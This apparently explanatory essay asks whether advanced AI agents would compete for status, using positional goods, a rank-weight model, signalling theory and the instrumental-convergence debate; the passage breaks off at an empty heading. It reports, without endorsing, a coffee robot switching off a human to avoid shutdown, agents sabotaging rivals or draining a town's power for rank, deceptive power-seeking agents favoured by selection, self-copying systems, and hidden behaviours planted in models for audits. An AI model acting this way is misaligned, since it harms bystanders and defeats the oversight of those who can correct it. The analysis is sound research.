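# Would advanced AI agents compete for status, and what would that mean for humans and other less capable beings?

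## What is status competition, and what would it mean for AI agents?

Status competition is rivalry over rank in the esteem of a group. Because rank is relative, one contestant can rise only if another falls. Sociologists and biologists have long studied this competition in humans and other animals. Whether advanced AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals by acting over many steps) would also compete for status is a newer question. It matters most for humans, animals and weaker AI systems, because they would live alongside these agents without being able to compete on equal terms.

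Suppose that five AI agents of equal ability run research laboratories in one region, and a public board ranks them by how often the other four adopt their proposals. The laboratories share an electricity supply with a town of 40,000 people. The agent in third place could double its computing for a month. The extra research would be worth less than the power it used, but it would probably lift the agent to the top of the board. An agent that cared only about research would not buy the extra power, but one that cared about its rank would have a reason to. If the others cared about rank too, they would have a reason to respond by buying more themselves. The town's electricity would become more expensive, even though none of the agents wished the town harm.

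### Status, dominance and prestige

Status is an agent's position in a ranking based on the respect or deference that others give it. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) takes a similar definition from sociology and applies it to AI. Because status depends on how others behave, an agent cannot give it to itself. High test scores, for example, do not give an agent status until other agents start deferring to high scorers.

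Rank also doesn't require any difference in ability. Barkett paired identical copies of one language model, labelled one a senior expert and the other a junior trainee, and found that the junior copy gave way more often. The experiment measured only how often the copies gave way, not whether they wanted others to give way to them.

Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, distinguish two routes to rank. Dominance rests on force or the threat of force, while prestige is deference that others give freely. They argue that prestige arises from learning, because people who want to copy a skilled person flatter and defer to that person to get close, and newcomers then use the pattern of deference to decide whom to copy. *Dominance in Humans*, by Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, similarly ties dominance to aggression and intimidation, and prestige to competence or the ability to benefit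 others. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, by Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), uses the same two routes to study social networks in rural Colombia.

In the example, an agent whose proposals keep working gains status through prestige. An agent that threatens to cut a rival's network connection unless the rival adopts its proposals gains status through dominance. The town might benefit from competition through prestige, for example by getting better medicines, but it is hard to see how it would benefit from competition through dominance.

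### Why more output does not make more rank

Growing more food helps when food is short, but greater output doesn't make high rank less scarce. If all five laboratories doubled their output, there would still be one first place and one last.

Rank is the clearest example of a positional good, a good whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in 1976 with a slightly different meaning. As Tyssedal (2025) interprets him in *What is a positional good?*, Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can barely be increased, if at all, without a loss of quality, such as old master paintings, unspoilt coastline and leadership jobs. Later, the economist Robert Frank used the term for goods that people value largely by comparison with others of the same kind, and the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift used it for goods whose value depends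 on the holder's place in the distribution. High status fits all these definitions, which is why Hirsch, in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, could hold that no amount of growth would satisfy the desire for distinction.

Growth can even increase the effort the contest takes. Hirsch's example was education. As more people compete for the same leading jobs, employers screen harder, and candidates spend more years qualifying for jobs that once required less. The number of these jobs hardly changes, so candidates as a group put in more effort for the same result.

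Tyssedal also points out that a fixed supply is enough to start a wasteful contest, even among people who don't care about status. Five agents bidding against each other for the last spare megawatt may only want the power. Building another power station would test this. If the bidding stops, the agents wanted power for their machines. If they keep outspending one another when there is electricity to spare, they are more likely to be competing for rank.

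*Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), a critical essay, objects that Hirsch's definition is far too broad and that he never shows why positional scarcity is a problem to solve rather than a fact to live with. A more hopeful reply is that there can be many status rankings instead of one. Tarko, in *Polycentric Status Contests*, argues that markets tend to split the worst contests into competing hierarchies and turn damaging ones into more useful contests for prestige. *Everyone can be high status in utopia* adds a physical reason to expect separate hierarchies. To a mind running a billion times faster than a human one, light would travel about a foot per subjective second, so distant groups could hardly keep up with one another and would develop their own local hierarchies.

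More rankings would mean more first places, but that would satisfy agents only if they cared about their place in the local ranking and not about how the rankings compare. The five laboratories in the example are also neighbours, so distance would do little to separate them.

The townspeople may have no interest in the board itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) distinguishes social goods that only AIs want, goods that only humans want and goods that both want. It points out that those with no direct use for a good may still care about it if it converts into something else. For example, places on the board would start to matter to the townspeople if the leaders got priority access to electricity.

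### A simple model

A relative preference is a preference about how one's own outcome compares with the outcomes of others. The simplest way to write one down, for two agents, is

U = x + β(x − y)

where x is the agent's own outcome, y is its rival's, and β, the rank weight, is how much the agent values its lead compared with its own absolute gain. The formula rearranges to U = (1 + β)x − βy, so any β above zero puts a negative weight on the rival's outcome.

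Suppose the agent has two offers. With a joint project, it would gain 3 units and its rival would gain 9. With an act of sabotage, it would lose 2 units and its rival would lose 10. The table shows the change in U from accepting each offer.

| Rank weight β | Joint project | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3 | −2 |
| 0.1 | +2.4 | −1.2 |
| 1 | −3 | +6 |
| 10 | −57 | +78 |

At β = 0, the agent ignores its rival's results, takes the project and doesn't sabotage its rival. With a small β, it still makes the same two choices, and would turn down only very lopsided deals or commit only sabotage that required giving up very little. By β = 1, it turns down the project and commits the sabotage. In general, the agent will give up as much as β/(1 + β) units of its own to destroy one unit of its rival's, which is about 0.09 units at β = 0.1 and half a unit at β = 1. As β grows, this limit approaches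 one unit, and the two agents are close to playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses.

Under the same formula, the effect of growth depends on whether it changes the gap between the agents. If both agents gain 10 units, each one's U rises by 10, whatever its β, because the gap stays the same. Doubling both outcomes also doubles the gap. An agent with 10 units facing a rival with 20 then goes from a U of 10 − 10β to 20 − 20β, so if its β is above 1, the doubling leaves it worse off.

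Economists and political scientists arrived at the same formula separately. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, use a general version in which a player weighs the other's payoff differently when ahead and when behind. Setting both weights to −β gives the formula above, a case of what they call competitive preferences. Most of their subjects did not behave that way. Across 29 games and 467 participants, few people gave up money to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff, and only a minority did so when it cost them nothing. Players who were ahead put substantial positive weight on the other's payoff, but those who were behind put almost none on it unless the other had treated them badly. The games were played for money, not respect, so they provide little evidence about how the same people behave when status is at stake, but the results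 are still a reason not to assume a high β wherever there is a rival.

The formula leaves out two things. It measures the size of an agent's lead, not its rank. An agent that cared only about its rank would fight hard over a narrow gap and ignore a wide one. The formula also has no term for the town. Suppose the agent does care about the town, and counts each unit the town loses as a loss of 1.5. With β = 0, it won't take a unit from the town, because the unit is worth only 1 to it. With β = 1, the agent's wish to be ahead raises the unit's value to 2, so it takes the unit even though it cares about the town as much as before.

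### Power, good work, approval and spite

Several other motives, including power-seeking, can produce the same behaviour as a wish for rank. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, defines power-seeking as action aimed mainly at control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. This definition does not include respect. An agent that secretly controlled the region's electricity while ranked last on the board would have a great deal of power and no status, and a pure power-seeker would be content with that. Power and status overlap when the power is over other agents, and they are hardest to tell apart in cases of dominance.

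An agent that wants to do a task well can judge its success without comparing itself to rivals. If it wants to cure a disease, its goal is met even if a rival finds the cure first. One way to test for this motive is to offer the agent a method that would improve its own work a little and its rivals' work a lot. An agent that cares about the work would accept, even though its rivals would gain more.

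Approval from a developer is also different from status, because a developer can approve of every agent at once. Agents compete for rank through approval only when the developer gives it by comparison, for example by keeping the best of five agents and retiring the rest. Seeking approval can also lower an agent's status, as when it grovels for favour. *Human Values Matter* lists sycophancy as a separate category, which covers flattery and submission toward an agent that seems powerful.

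Spite is the hardest motive to separate from status-seeking. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, and they name excessive concern for status as a separate risk. In the formula, an agent that simply dislikes its rival's success, with U = x − 0.5y, makes exactly the same choices as a status-seeker with β = 1. But a status-seeker never gives up more than one unit to destroy one of its rival's, because it would end up further behind. An agent that gives up two units to destroy one wants the damage itself, as does an agent that keeps harming a rival that has already left the ranking.

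A chess program can play to win without competing for status. Its gain is its opponent's loss because of the rules of chess. The program chooses moves that lead to winning positions, regardless of its rating or who hears of the result, so it would play the same moves if ratings were abolished.

Tournaments can give AI agents a reason to harm each other even if the agents feel no spite and don't care about rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which programs repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Occasionally, a player can take 100 points from an opponent's score without losing points or being detected. If prizes depend on points, the player has no reason to do this. If they depend on rank, it always has a reason, even if it must make a small sacrifice. Oesterheld proposes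 splitting the field in two, so that each program plays only against the other half and is ranked only within its own. Harming an opponent then doesn't improve a program's rank. Oesterheld concedes that outsiders could merge the two rankings, and that the incentive would return if the merged ranking carried prestige.

### For its own sake, or for what it brings

An agent wants something terminally if it wants it for its own sake, and instrumentally if it wants it for what it brings. For example, an agent might want a good reputation only to get work. If clients hire every agent above some standard of reliability, all of them can meet it without competing for rank. If clients hire only the top-ranked agent, the agent has to seek status, but only instrumentally. Once guaranteed a year of contracts, it should lose interest in its rank, whereas an agent that wanted the top rank terminally would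 take the contracts and still try to rank first.

In international relations, for example, the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states worry about relative gains because, with no authority above them, their security depends on how strong they are compared with others. *Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) examines Grieco's formula, which is the one above with k in place of β, and finds its implications less pessimistic than Grieco intended. Suppose a deal brings one state 25 units and its partner 60. With k = 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so it signs. Lieshout also objects that Grieco overlooked what happens without the deal. For example, a state facing certain destruction will join an alliance even if its ally benefits far more.

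An instrumental concern for rank changes in this way with circumstances because the state wanted rank only as a means to survival. If the state had a terminal concern, valuing rank for its own sake, its other goals would have to outweigh that concern. New rules, such as guaranteed contracts or a split tournament, can remove an instrumental motive, but a terminal one stays with the agent in any setting.

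Even where rank is useful, an agent will not necessarily do whatever it takes to get it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar argument about power. Someone predicting catastrophe must show both that agents would find power useful and that they would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's disempowerment to get it. The same two steps apply to status, and the second depends partly on how much the agent cares about the town.

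### Why there must be many agents

All of this assumes several agents of similar ability. A single AI far stronger than everything else would have no peers to outrank, though it might still be dangerous for other reasons. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the usefulness of power for many different goals predicts an agent's behaviour best when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This is the worry about a single dominant AI, and it doesn't involve status. Such an AI could conceivably want deference from humans, but it would be ruling over inferiors rather than competing with them.

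Other writers expect advanced AIs to exist alongside other agents. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory for ways that several mutually powerful agents might coexist without one side subjugating or eradicating the other. Barnett (2025), in *We probably won't just play status games with each other after AGI*, expects AIs to take part in human status games as participants and peers.

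The number of agents also affects how much they gain by harming each other. If an agent compares itself with the average of ten rivals instead of a single rival, a unit of damage to one of them lowers the average by only a tenth of a unit, and at β = 1 the most the agent will give up to cause that damage falls from half a unit to a twentieth. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) similarly concludes that concern for relative gains can block cooperation between two states but matters much less with more than two. Oesterheld adds an exception: if only two contestants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, they are in effect in a two-player contest, however many others are competing.

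A thousand copies of a single model that all want the same disease cured count as one agent for this purpose. But if each copy wants to be first, they are a thousand rivals, even though their written goals would be identical.

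## Does intelligence bring a wish for rank?

People often assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would want to be in charge. In 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that this confuses being clever with wanting to dominate. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans evolved as social and often violent primates. Intelligence helped our ancestors to dominate others and to reproduce, so we tend to think that intelligence and the drive to dominate go together.
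2. Intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal, and it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.
4. AI can therefore serve whatever goals people set for it, and people are unlikely to end up under its control by accident.

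The psychologist Steven Pinker makes nearly the same argument in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which is separate from having the goal. Humans both reason and want to beat rivals and amass resources because their brains evolved through natural selection, which is competitive. Pinker thinks stories of AI takeover project the psychology of alpha males onto intelligence in general. Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes an earlier version of the argument, in which Pinker suggested that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

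LeCun has since gone further. Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission* reports posts in which LeCun wrote that evolution gave humans drives for both dominance and submission, and that AI assistants would have only the drive to submit. In a later post, described in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun listed subservience to humans and empathy among the guardrails that engineers should build in. In a 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be better at research than their human boss but still work on what the boss chooses.

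The 2019 argument was that AI would lack a drive to dominate because nothing had put one there. In these later statements, LeCun instead expects AI to be submissive because engineers will make it so. This forecast about engineering could be wrong even if the whole 2019 argument is right. It also covers only how AI treats humans. The five agents in the laboratory example could all obey their developers without question, and each could still want to finish above the other four.

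### Elephants, orangutans and citations

Zador and LeCun's evidence comes mostly from animals. Female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live largely alone. The females don't seek dominance, though competing males sometimes fight over them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

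These examples support the modest conclusion that intelligence isn't what makes an animal fight for dominance, since nobody would explain the difference between male and female elephants by saying that the males are cleverer. But the same examples fit badly with a later post by LeCun, which The Decoder covered in *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*. LeCun traced the drive to dominate to life in a hierarchical social species, saying that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have it and orangutans don't. Yet female elephants are more social than the males and less hierarchical, and male orangutans fight even though they live alone.

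The fighting males all compete for a prize that one can win only at another's expense. If that is the cause of the fighting, then whether AI agents are social matters less than whether they have something to fight over, as five agents that share an electricity supply do. The comparison also covers only a handful of species, all of which evolved by natural selection, so it can't show what a mind with a different origin would want.

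These examples all concern dominance, not prestige. A scientist with no wish to run the department may still care a lot about citations, and LeCun describes something like this in the 2026 conversation. He says researchers can't be motivated only by products that may be twenty years away, so they need to "score something sooner", and conference papers and citations let them do that. A staff of brilliant assistants who never wanted the boss's job could therefore still compete hard with one another for prestige.

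The logical part of the argument also applies to prestige, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply a wish for admiration. But the peacefulness of elephants and low testosterone levels aren't evidence about that wish.

### Dominance without a drive

The main reply to Zador and LeCun is that although intelligence doesn't supply goals, an agent may still seek dominance because dominance helps it achieve whatever goal it already has.

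The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a very simple version in a public exchange in 2019, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Suppose a robot's only reward is 1 for fetching coffee. There is a chance p that a human will switch the robot off before it gets there, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. So it presses the button, however small p is, even without hatred, desire for power or a survival instinct.

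Zador objected that attacking people is risky in the real world, because they retaliate and could build other robots for protection. If pressing the button in the example has a chance r of ruining the errand, the robot expects 1 − r from pressing and will press only if r is smaller than p. With p at 1% and r at 20%, it leaves the human alone. LeCun objected that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards, and a penalty for harming people would work the same way as r. Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time, such as social media systems that maximise clicks.

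Yoshua Bengio, another deep-learning pioneer, summed up the exchange as a disagreement about whether designers can close the gap between the objectives they give machines and what people value. He thought it reasonable to expect that they would, but not certain. The alignment researcher TurnTrout, in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complains that everyone involved missed the real issue, which is how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that an agent learns to seek it. This criticism seems right, because Russell's example proves that an agent can seek control without any drive for it, but doesn't show how often real values of p and r would make this worthwhile.

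Critics of LeCun's "apex species" post similarly replied that two agents with different goals can come into conflict, and that the more capable one may win whether or not it enjoys winning. People poison the ants in their kitchen without having an instinct to do so, and mostly without enjoying it. The critics also pointed out that designers would first have to learn how to build a clever but docile AI staff.

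This reply applies to status only if deference from others would help the agent reach its goal. People who poison ants aren't trying to gain the ants' respect. Similarly, the coffee robot only needs the human out of the way, and an unconscious human would meet that need without being able to defer to anyone.

An agent could behave as if it sought status without having a drive for it. Suppose that one of the five laboratory agents cares only about research and threatens a rival to get computing time. If the rival gives in, the other agents may learn to give way too, and the first agent gains rank although it wanted only the computing time. It could also gain rank by being so useful that the others leave more and more decisions to it. Neither case shows that agents would come to want status for its own sake.

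LeCun gave Russell two further answers, which matter more for status than for the coffee example. The first was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Likewise, an agent that seeks rank only to win contracts would have no reason to seek it once it had won them, but an agent with an open-ended task, such as running a laboratory, might never finish. The second answer was that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. If they didn't, LeCun argued, solitary animals such as orangutans would show domination behaviour too. But an animal that lives alone has little to gain from dominating others, so the absence of this behaviour doesn't show that instrumental motives are weak.

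### Natural selection or domestication?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, challenged the claim that AI has escaped natural selection. Boudry and Friederich explain in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must inherit them. AI systems differ from one another, some do better in the market than others, and developers base new systems on the successful ones. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals, and thinks these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

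The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. But they note that dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient dogs, because breeders kill aggressive animals or stop them from reproducing. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Blind selection favours whatever helps a creature leave descendants, which usually includes selfishness, but a breeder can favour unselfish animals instead. Humans still decide which AI systems to develop and release, so on this view AI is domesticated.

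They also point out that traits spread differently in AI than in biological evolution. AI companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so a system can inherit traits from several lineages, and engineers can redesign a system all at once instead of waiting for small mutations to add up. Fierce competition between companies also doesn't have to produce aggressive products. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying became much safer because passengers wanted safety.

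Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army could deliberately breed lethal AI systems, just as some breeders have produced vicious dogs. An agent that understood the selection criteria might hide its selfishness to pass, but Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent would have to be selfish already, so this can't explain where the selfishness came from. They agree with Hendrycks that a drive for dominance could well evolve if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which he wrote alone, Boudry says that their joint work left Friederich less worried about evolution producing selfish AI, and left Boudry himself more inclined to take evolutionary scenarios seriously.

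By 2026, the dispute was largely about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this distinction closely resembles the one between domestication and blind evolution, and that the dangerous scenario is further away than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that breeding can go wrong too, because developers must judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge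 that this ability did not evolve, but say it would allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

Even uncontrolled evolution might not produce purely selfish AI. In the mathematical model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI lineage that helps humans reproduces less at first, but its help can also strengthen the humans who support AI systems. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because the mixture grows faster in the long run than either would alone.

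AI systems might also direct their own evolution. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) finds that this is the fastest way for a population to adapt in the long run, if its members learn well enough. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that such evolution would not be blind. But humans wouldn't control it either, and what the agents selected for would depend on what they already wanted. If they cared about rank, they might design successors that were better at winning it.

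Most of this dispute is about selfishness, here meaning a wish to survive and perhaps to reproduce. An agent can be selfish in this sense without caring what others think of it. Blind selection would favour a wish for rank only where rank led to more copies of the agent, as it leads to more offspring for male elephants. Such a wish could evolve if the agent at the top of the laboratories' board received the most computing power to run copies of itself, but it is hard to see why it would if every agent received the same amount whatever its rank.

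Domestication doesn't rule out a wish for rank either. Boudry and Friederich note that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals, or towards anyone but their owner. Developers could similarly remove all hostility towards users but leave rivalry between agents in place, especially if it made the agents work harder. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is the opposite of competitive, because the pressures on it favour systems that are useful and submissive, even sycophantic. But an assistant that is eager to please its users might also want to please them more than any other assistant does.

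AI could also acquire a drive for status without natural selection acting on it. Boudry concedes that breeders have never fully removed wolf traits from dogs, which is why dogs still sometimes bite. Language models have no wild ancestor, but they learned from the writing of a species that competes for status. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* holds that human-like language is no reason to expect human-like motives, and a model can indeed describe envy without feeling it. But we can't tell from how AI systems came to exist what they picked up from that writing.

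Zador, LeCun and Pinker are therefore right that intelligence alone does not imply a wish for rank. Advanced agents will compete for status only if rank is useful to them or if their training, including the selection of some systems over others, has made them care about it.

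## Would rank be useful to agents that do not want it for its own sake?

Suppose none of the five laboratory agents cares what the others think of it, and each wants only to get its research done. An agent could still have good reasons to aim for the top of the board, because the others do more for agents that rank highly.

Economists have studied the same possibility in humans. *The Social Basis of Interdependent Preferences* (Postlewaite, 1997) points out that people can't just buy some of the things they want, such as a seat on a charity's board, an invitation to the White House or a good marriage partner. Rank often decides who gets them. *Social Norms, Savings Behavior, and Growth* (Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, 1992) presents a model in which people care only about what they and their children consume. Couples share their wealth, so everyone prefers a rich partner, and the richest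 men pair up with the richest women. People therefore save extra to get ahead of their competitors. They would seem to an outsider to enjoy being richer than others, although nobody in the model does.

### What rank buys

A joint project is the closest thing a laboratory agent has to a marriage. The most able agent has time for only one or two such projects, so it will look for partners it believes are nearly as able as itself. Hopkins's *Job Market Signalling of Relative Position, or Becker Married to Spence* models a labour market that works this way. The best worker gets the best job, so each worker's earnings depend on relative position.

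Rank can also bring credit, because an agent that lends computing time wants it back and will prefer borrowers with a good record. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats an AI agent's reputation as a kind of capital that brings in more business as the agent's ratings improve and its record grows longer. But an agent can also exploit its reputation by cheating on one large job, abandoning its identity and starting again under a new one. If new identities are easy to create and a good record is quick to rebuild, reputation alone may not keep an agent honest.

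Current AI agents don't always reward a good record. *CoopEval* (2026) found that language-model agents cooperated significantly less when they had to rely on reputation than when they played the same partner repeatedly. They even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

Rank brings deference in disputes. If two agents both want the last spare megawatt, the one that expects to lose does better to give way than to fight, so a reputation for winning saves its holder a lot of fighting. That advantage also makes bluffing attractive. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* models a society loosely based on paper wasps, in which middle-ranking members can scare off opponents by pretending to belong to the top caste. Only very severe punishment, kept up for a long time, eliminated deception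 from the model.

Even very fast agents have limited attention. If a thousand of them publish proposals every hour, none can study every proposal. Newcomers in Henrich and Gil-White's account have the same problem, and they solve it by copying whoever others defer to. AI agents could similarly start with proposals from the highest-ranked agents. A good proposal from a low-ranked agent might then go unread.

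### Why agents would display

In each case, an agent's rank stands in for something the others can't easily see, such as its ability or honesty. Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that this is already a problem for AI agents that delegate work to one another. The protocols they use specify how to request a service, but not how often the result is correct. If a task passes through three agents that are each right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time, and the caller gets no warning.

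Mittal compares this to a used-car market in which buyers can't recognise the bad cars, or "lemons". Callers can offer every agent only an average level of trust, so an agent that spends heavily on being reliable earns no more than one that merely claims to be. Reliable agents then stop spending on reliability or leave the market. The argument is theoretical, and Mittal reports no measurements of real agent markets.

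One solution is a costly signal, a display that others believe because faking it would not be worthwhile. Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* how this could work for education. Even if studying for a degree taught nothing useful, employers could treat the degree as evidence of ability if able people found it easier to get. If a degree were equally hard for everyone to get, able and less able people would make the same choice, and employers could not use it to tell them apart.

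The same reasoning applies to the laboratories. Suppose an agent gains 6 units if the others believe it is high-quality, and nothing if they don't. It can display its quality by running an enormous and pointless computation in public. For each unit of display, a high-quality agent loses 1, because its methods are efficient, and a low-quality agent loses 3. The table shows what each would have left if the display convinced the others.

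| Units of display | High-quality agent | Low-quality agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 0 | −12 |

A display of 1 unit doesn't show that an agent is high-quality, because a low-quality agent would have a net gain of 3 from copying it. At 2 units, a low-quality agent would lose as much as it gained by copying, so it has no reason to do so, while a high-quality agent still has a net gain of 4. Any display between 2 and 6 units would also distinguish the two, but 2 is the smallest that does.

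If an inspector could establish an agent's quality for a fee of 0.5, a high-quality agent would keep 5.5 instead of 4, so it would pay the inspector and stop displaying. Any fee below 2 would have the same effect. Low-quality agents would not pay for an audit that exposed them, and the other agents would soon learn that a missing certificate meant low quality.

Agents may not settle on the smallest display that would work. If everyone has come to expect 5 units, an agent that shows only 2 will convince nobody. Spence's example has infinitely many possible standards for the same reason, and he showed that signalling can leave everyone worse off, including the people it favours. Suppose that 80% of the agents are of high quality and that, without any display, the others treat each agent as average, so each gets 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. If high-quality agents display 2 units, they get 6 − 2 = 4 and the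 rest get nothing. All the agents would prefer to have no displays, but a high-quality agent that stopped alone would look like a low-quality one.

Agents might gain somewhat from better partnerships, since display helps able agents find one another. Hoppe, Moldovanu and Sela, in *The Theory of Assortative Matching Based on Costly Signals*, identify general conditions under which the cost of the signals cancels out the extra output from better matching.

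Biologists long held a stronger view, the Handicap Principle, on which signals such as the peacock's tail are honest because they are costly. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) calls this idea erroneous. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) uses a general mathematical model to show that an honest signal can cost its sender nothing, or even benefit the sender. In the laboratory example, a low-quality agent's own cost of 3 per unit deters it. If display cost a high-quality agent nothing, 2 units would therefore still be enough, and the high-quality agent would keep all 6.

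An agent could therefore show its ability by solving a hard problem that it wanted to solve anyway. Agents whose quality is hidden have a reason to display it, but they don't have to waste the town's electricity to do so.

### Bostrom's three doubts

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether display would last among much more advanced minds. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, was worried that efficient but joyless minds might outcompete those that enjoy art, play and friendship. One might hope that such activities would survive as hard-to-fake signals of fitness or wealth. He thought this possible, but gave three reasons to doubt it:

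1. Many of nature's showiest displays evolved to attract mates, and technologically mature beings may reproduce asexually, for instance by copying themselves.
2. Such beings may have cheaper ways to prove things about themselves. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits and Rolex watches, and future auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly.
3. Even if display survived, much of it might have no value in itself, as with the potlatch ceremonies in which chiefs publicly destroyed their own wealth.

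The first reason is weaker for AI agents than it looks. An agent that copies itself doesn't need a mate, but it may still need collaborators, lenders and allies, and they will want to know what it is like. The third reason means we shouldn't welcome display, but it doesn't make display less likely.

The second reason is by far the strongest, and it matches the audit in the example. An agent could easily prove a true claim to an auditor, though it would still be hard to get a false one past them. Postlewaite makes a similar prediction about people, which he had not tested. If they buy expensive cars partly to show that they are rich, they should spend less on them in small communities, where neighbours already know who has money.

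Inspection could also only partly replace display. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) adds employers with some direct knowledge of workers' ability to Spence's model. Some able workers then stop signalling and go to the better-informed employers. The more workers rely on these employers, the more the employers gain from using their expertise, and the more they use it, the more workers rely on them. The same market can therefore settle into either a lot of signalling or a little. Similarly, agents that could inspect one another might keep displaying for some time because few others had started to inspect.

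### How well could AI agents inspect one another?

AI agents have an advantage over humans here, because others could in principle read their code. Game theorists study an idealized version of this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player submits a program that can read the other's program, cooperation becomes stable. The simplest program that achieves this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself.

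Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a more flexible program, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues also note that real agents usually have only partial access to one another. They may be able to question another agent without seeing inside it, or know only that it comes from the same family of models. In the paper's experiments, the more the programs could learn about one another, the more they cooperated.

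Reading code has been harder in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the programs in a 2013 tournament could read their opponents' code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it. But those programs were written for a simple game. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, as well as on its instructions and memory, so having its code is not enough to know what it values.

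Agents also can't rely on asking each other about their objectives. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to Llama 3.3, an ordinary language model. It falsely confessed on four of them, including one about having a hidden objective. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers planted secret behaviours in 56 models and had AI investigators look for them. The investigators did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside. They often left useful tools unused or misread the results. More capable agents will probably be better investigators, but the agents they investigate may also be better at hiding things.

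Ability is easier to check than values, because one agent can give another a task whose answer it already knows. Mittal proposes that independent parties run public tests and publish signed records that anyone can reproduce, so that callers needn't trust the tester's word. But an operator can replace the model behind an advertised service, which makes earlier results useless, and some abilities are too expensive to test again. Intentions are harder to check, because an agent that means to cheat later can pass every test today.

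A bond may reveal an agent's intentions better than an inspection. Mittal, and separately Gatta and colleagues, suggest that agents put up a stake, which they forfeit if they cheat. An agent that means to behave expects its money back, so the bond costs it far less than it would cost a cheat. However, Gatta and colleagues find that larger stakes can make honest work more expensive too.

In the near future, audits may replace displays of ability long before they replace displays of good intentions. Agents would still value a long, clean record because it is some of the best evidence of how another agent will act.

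### Status symbols that prove nothing

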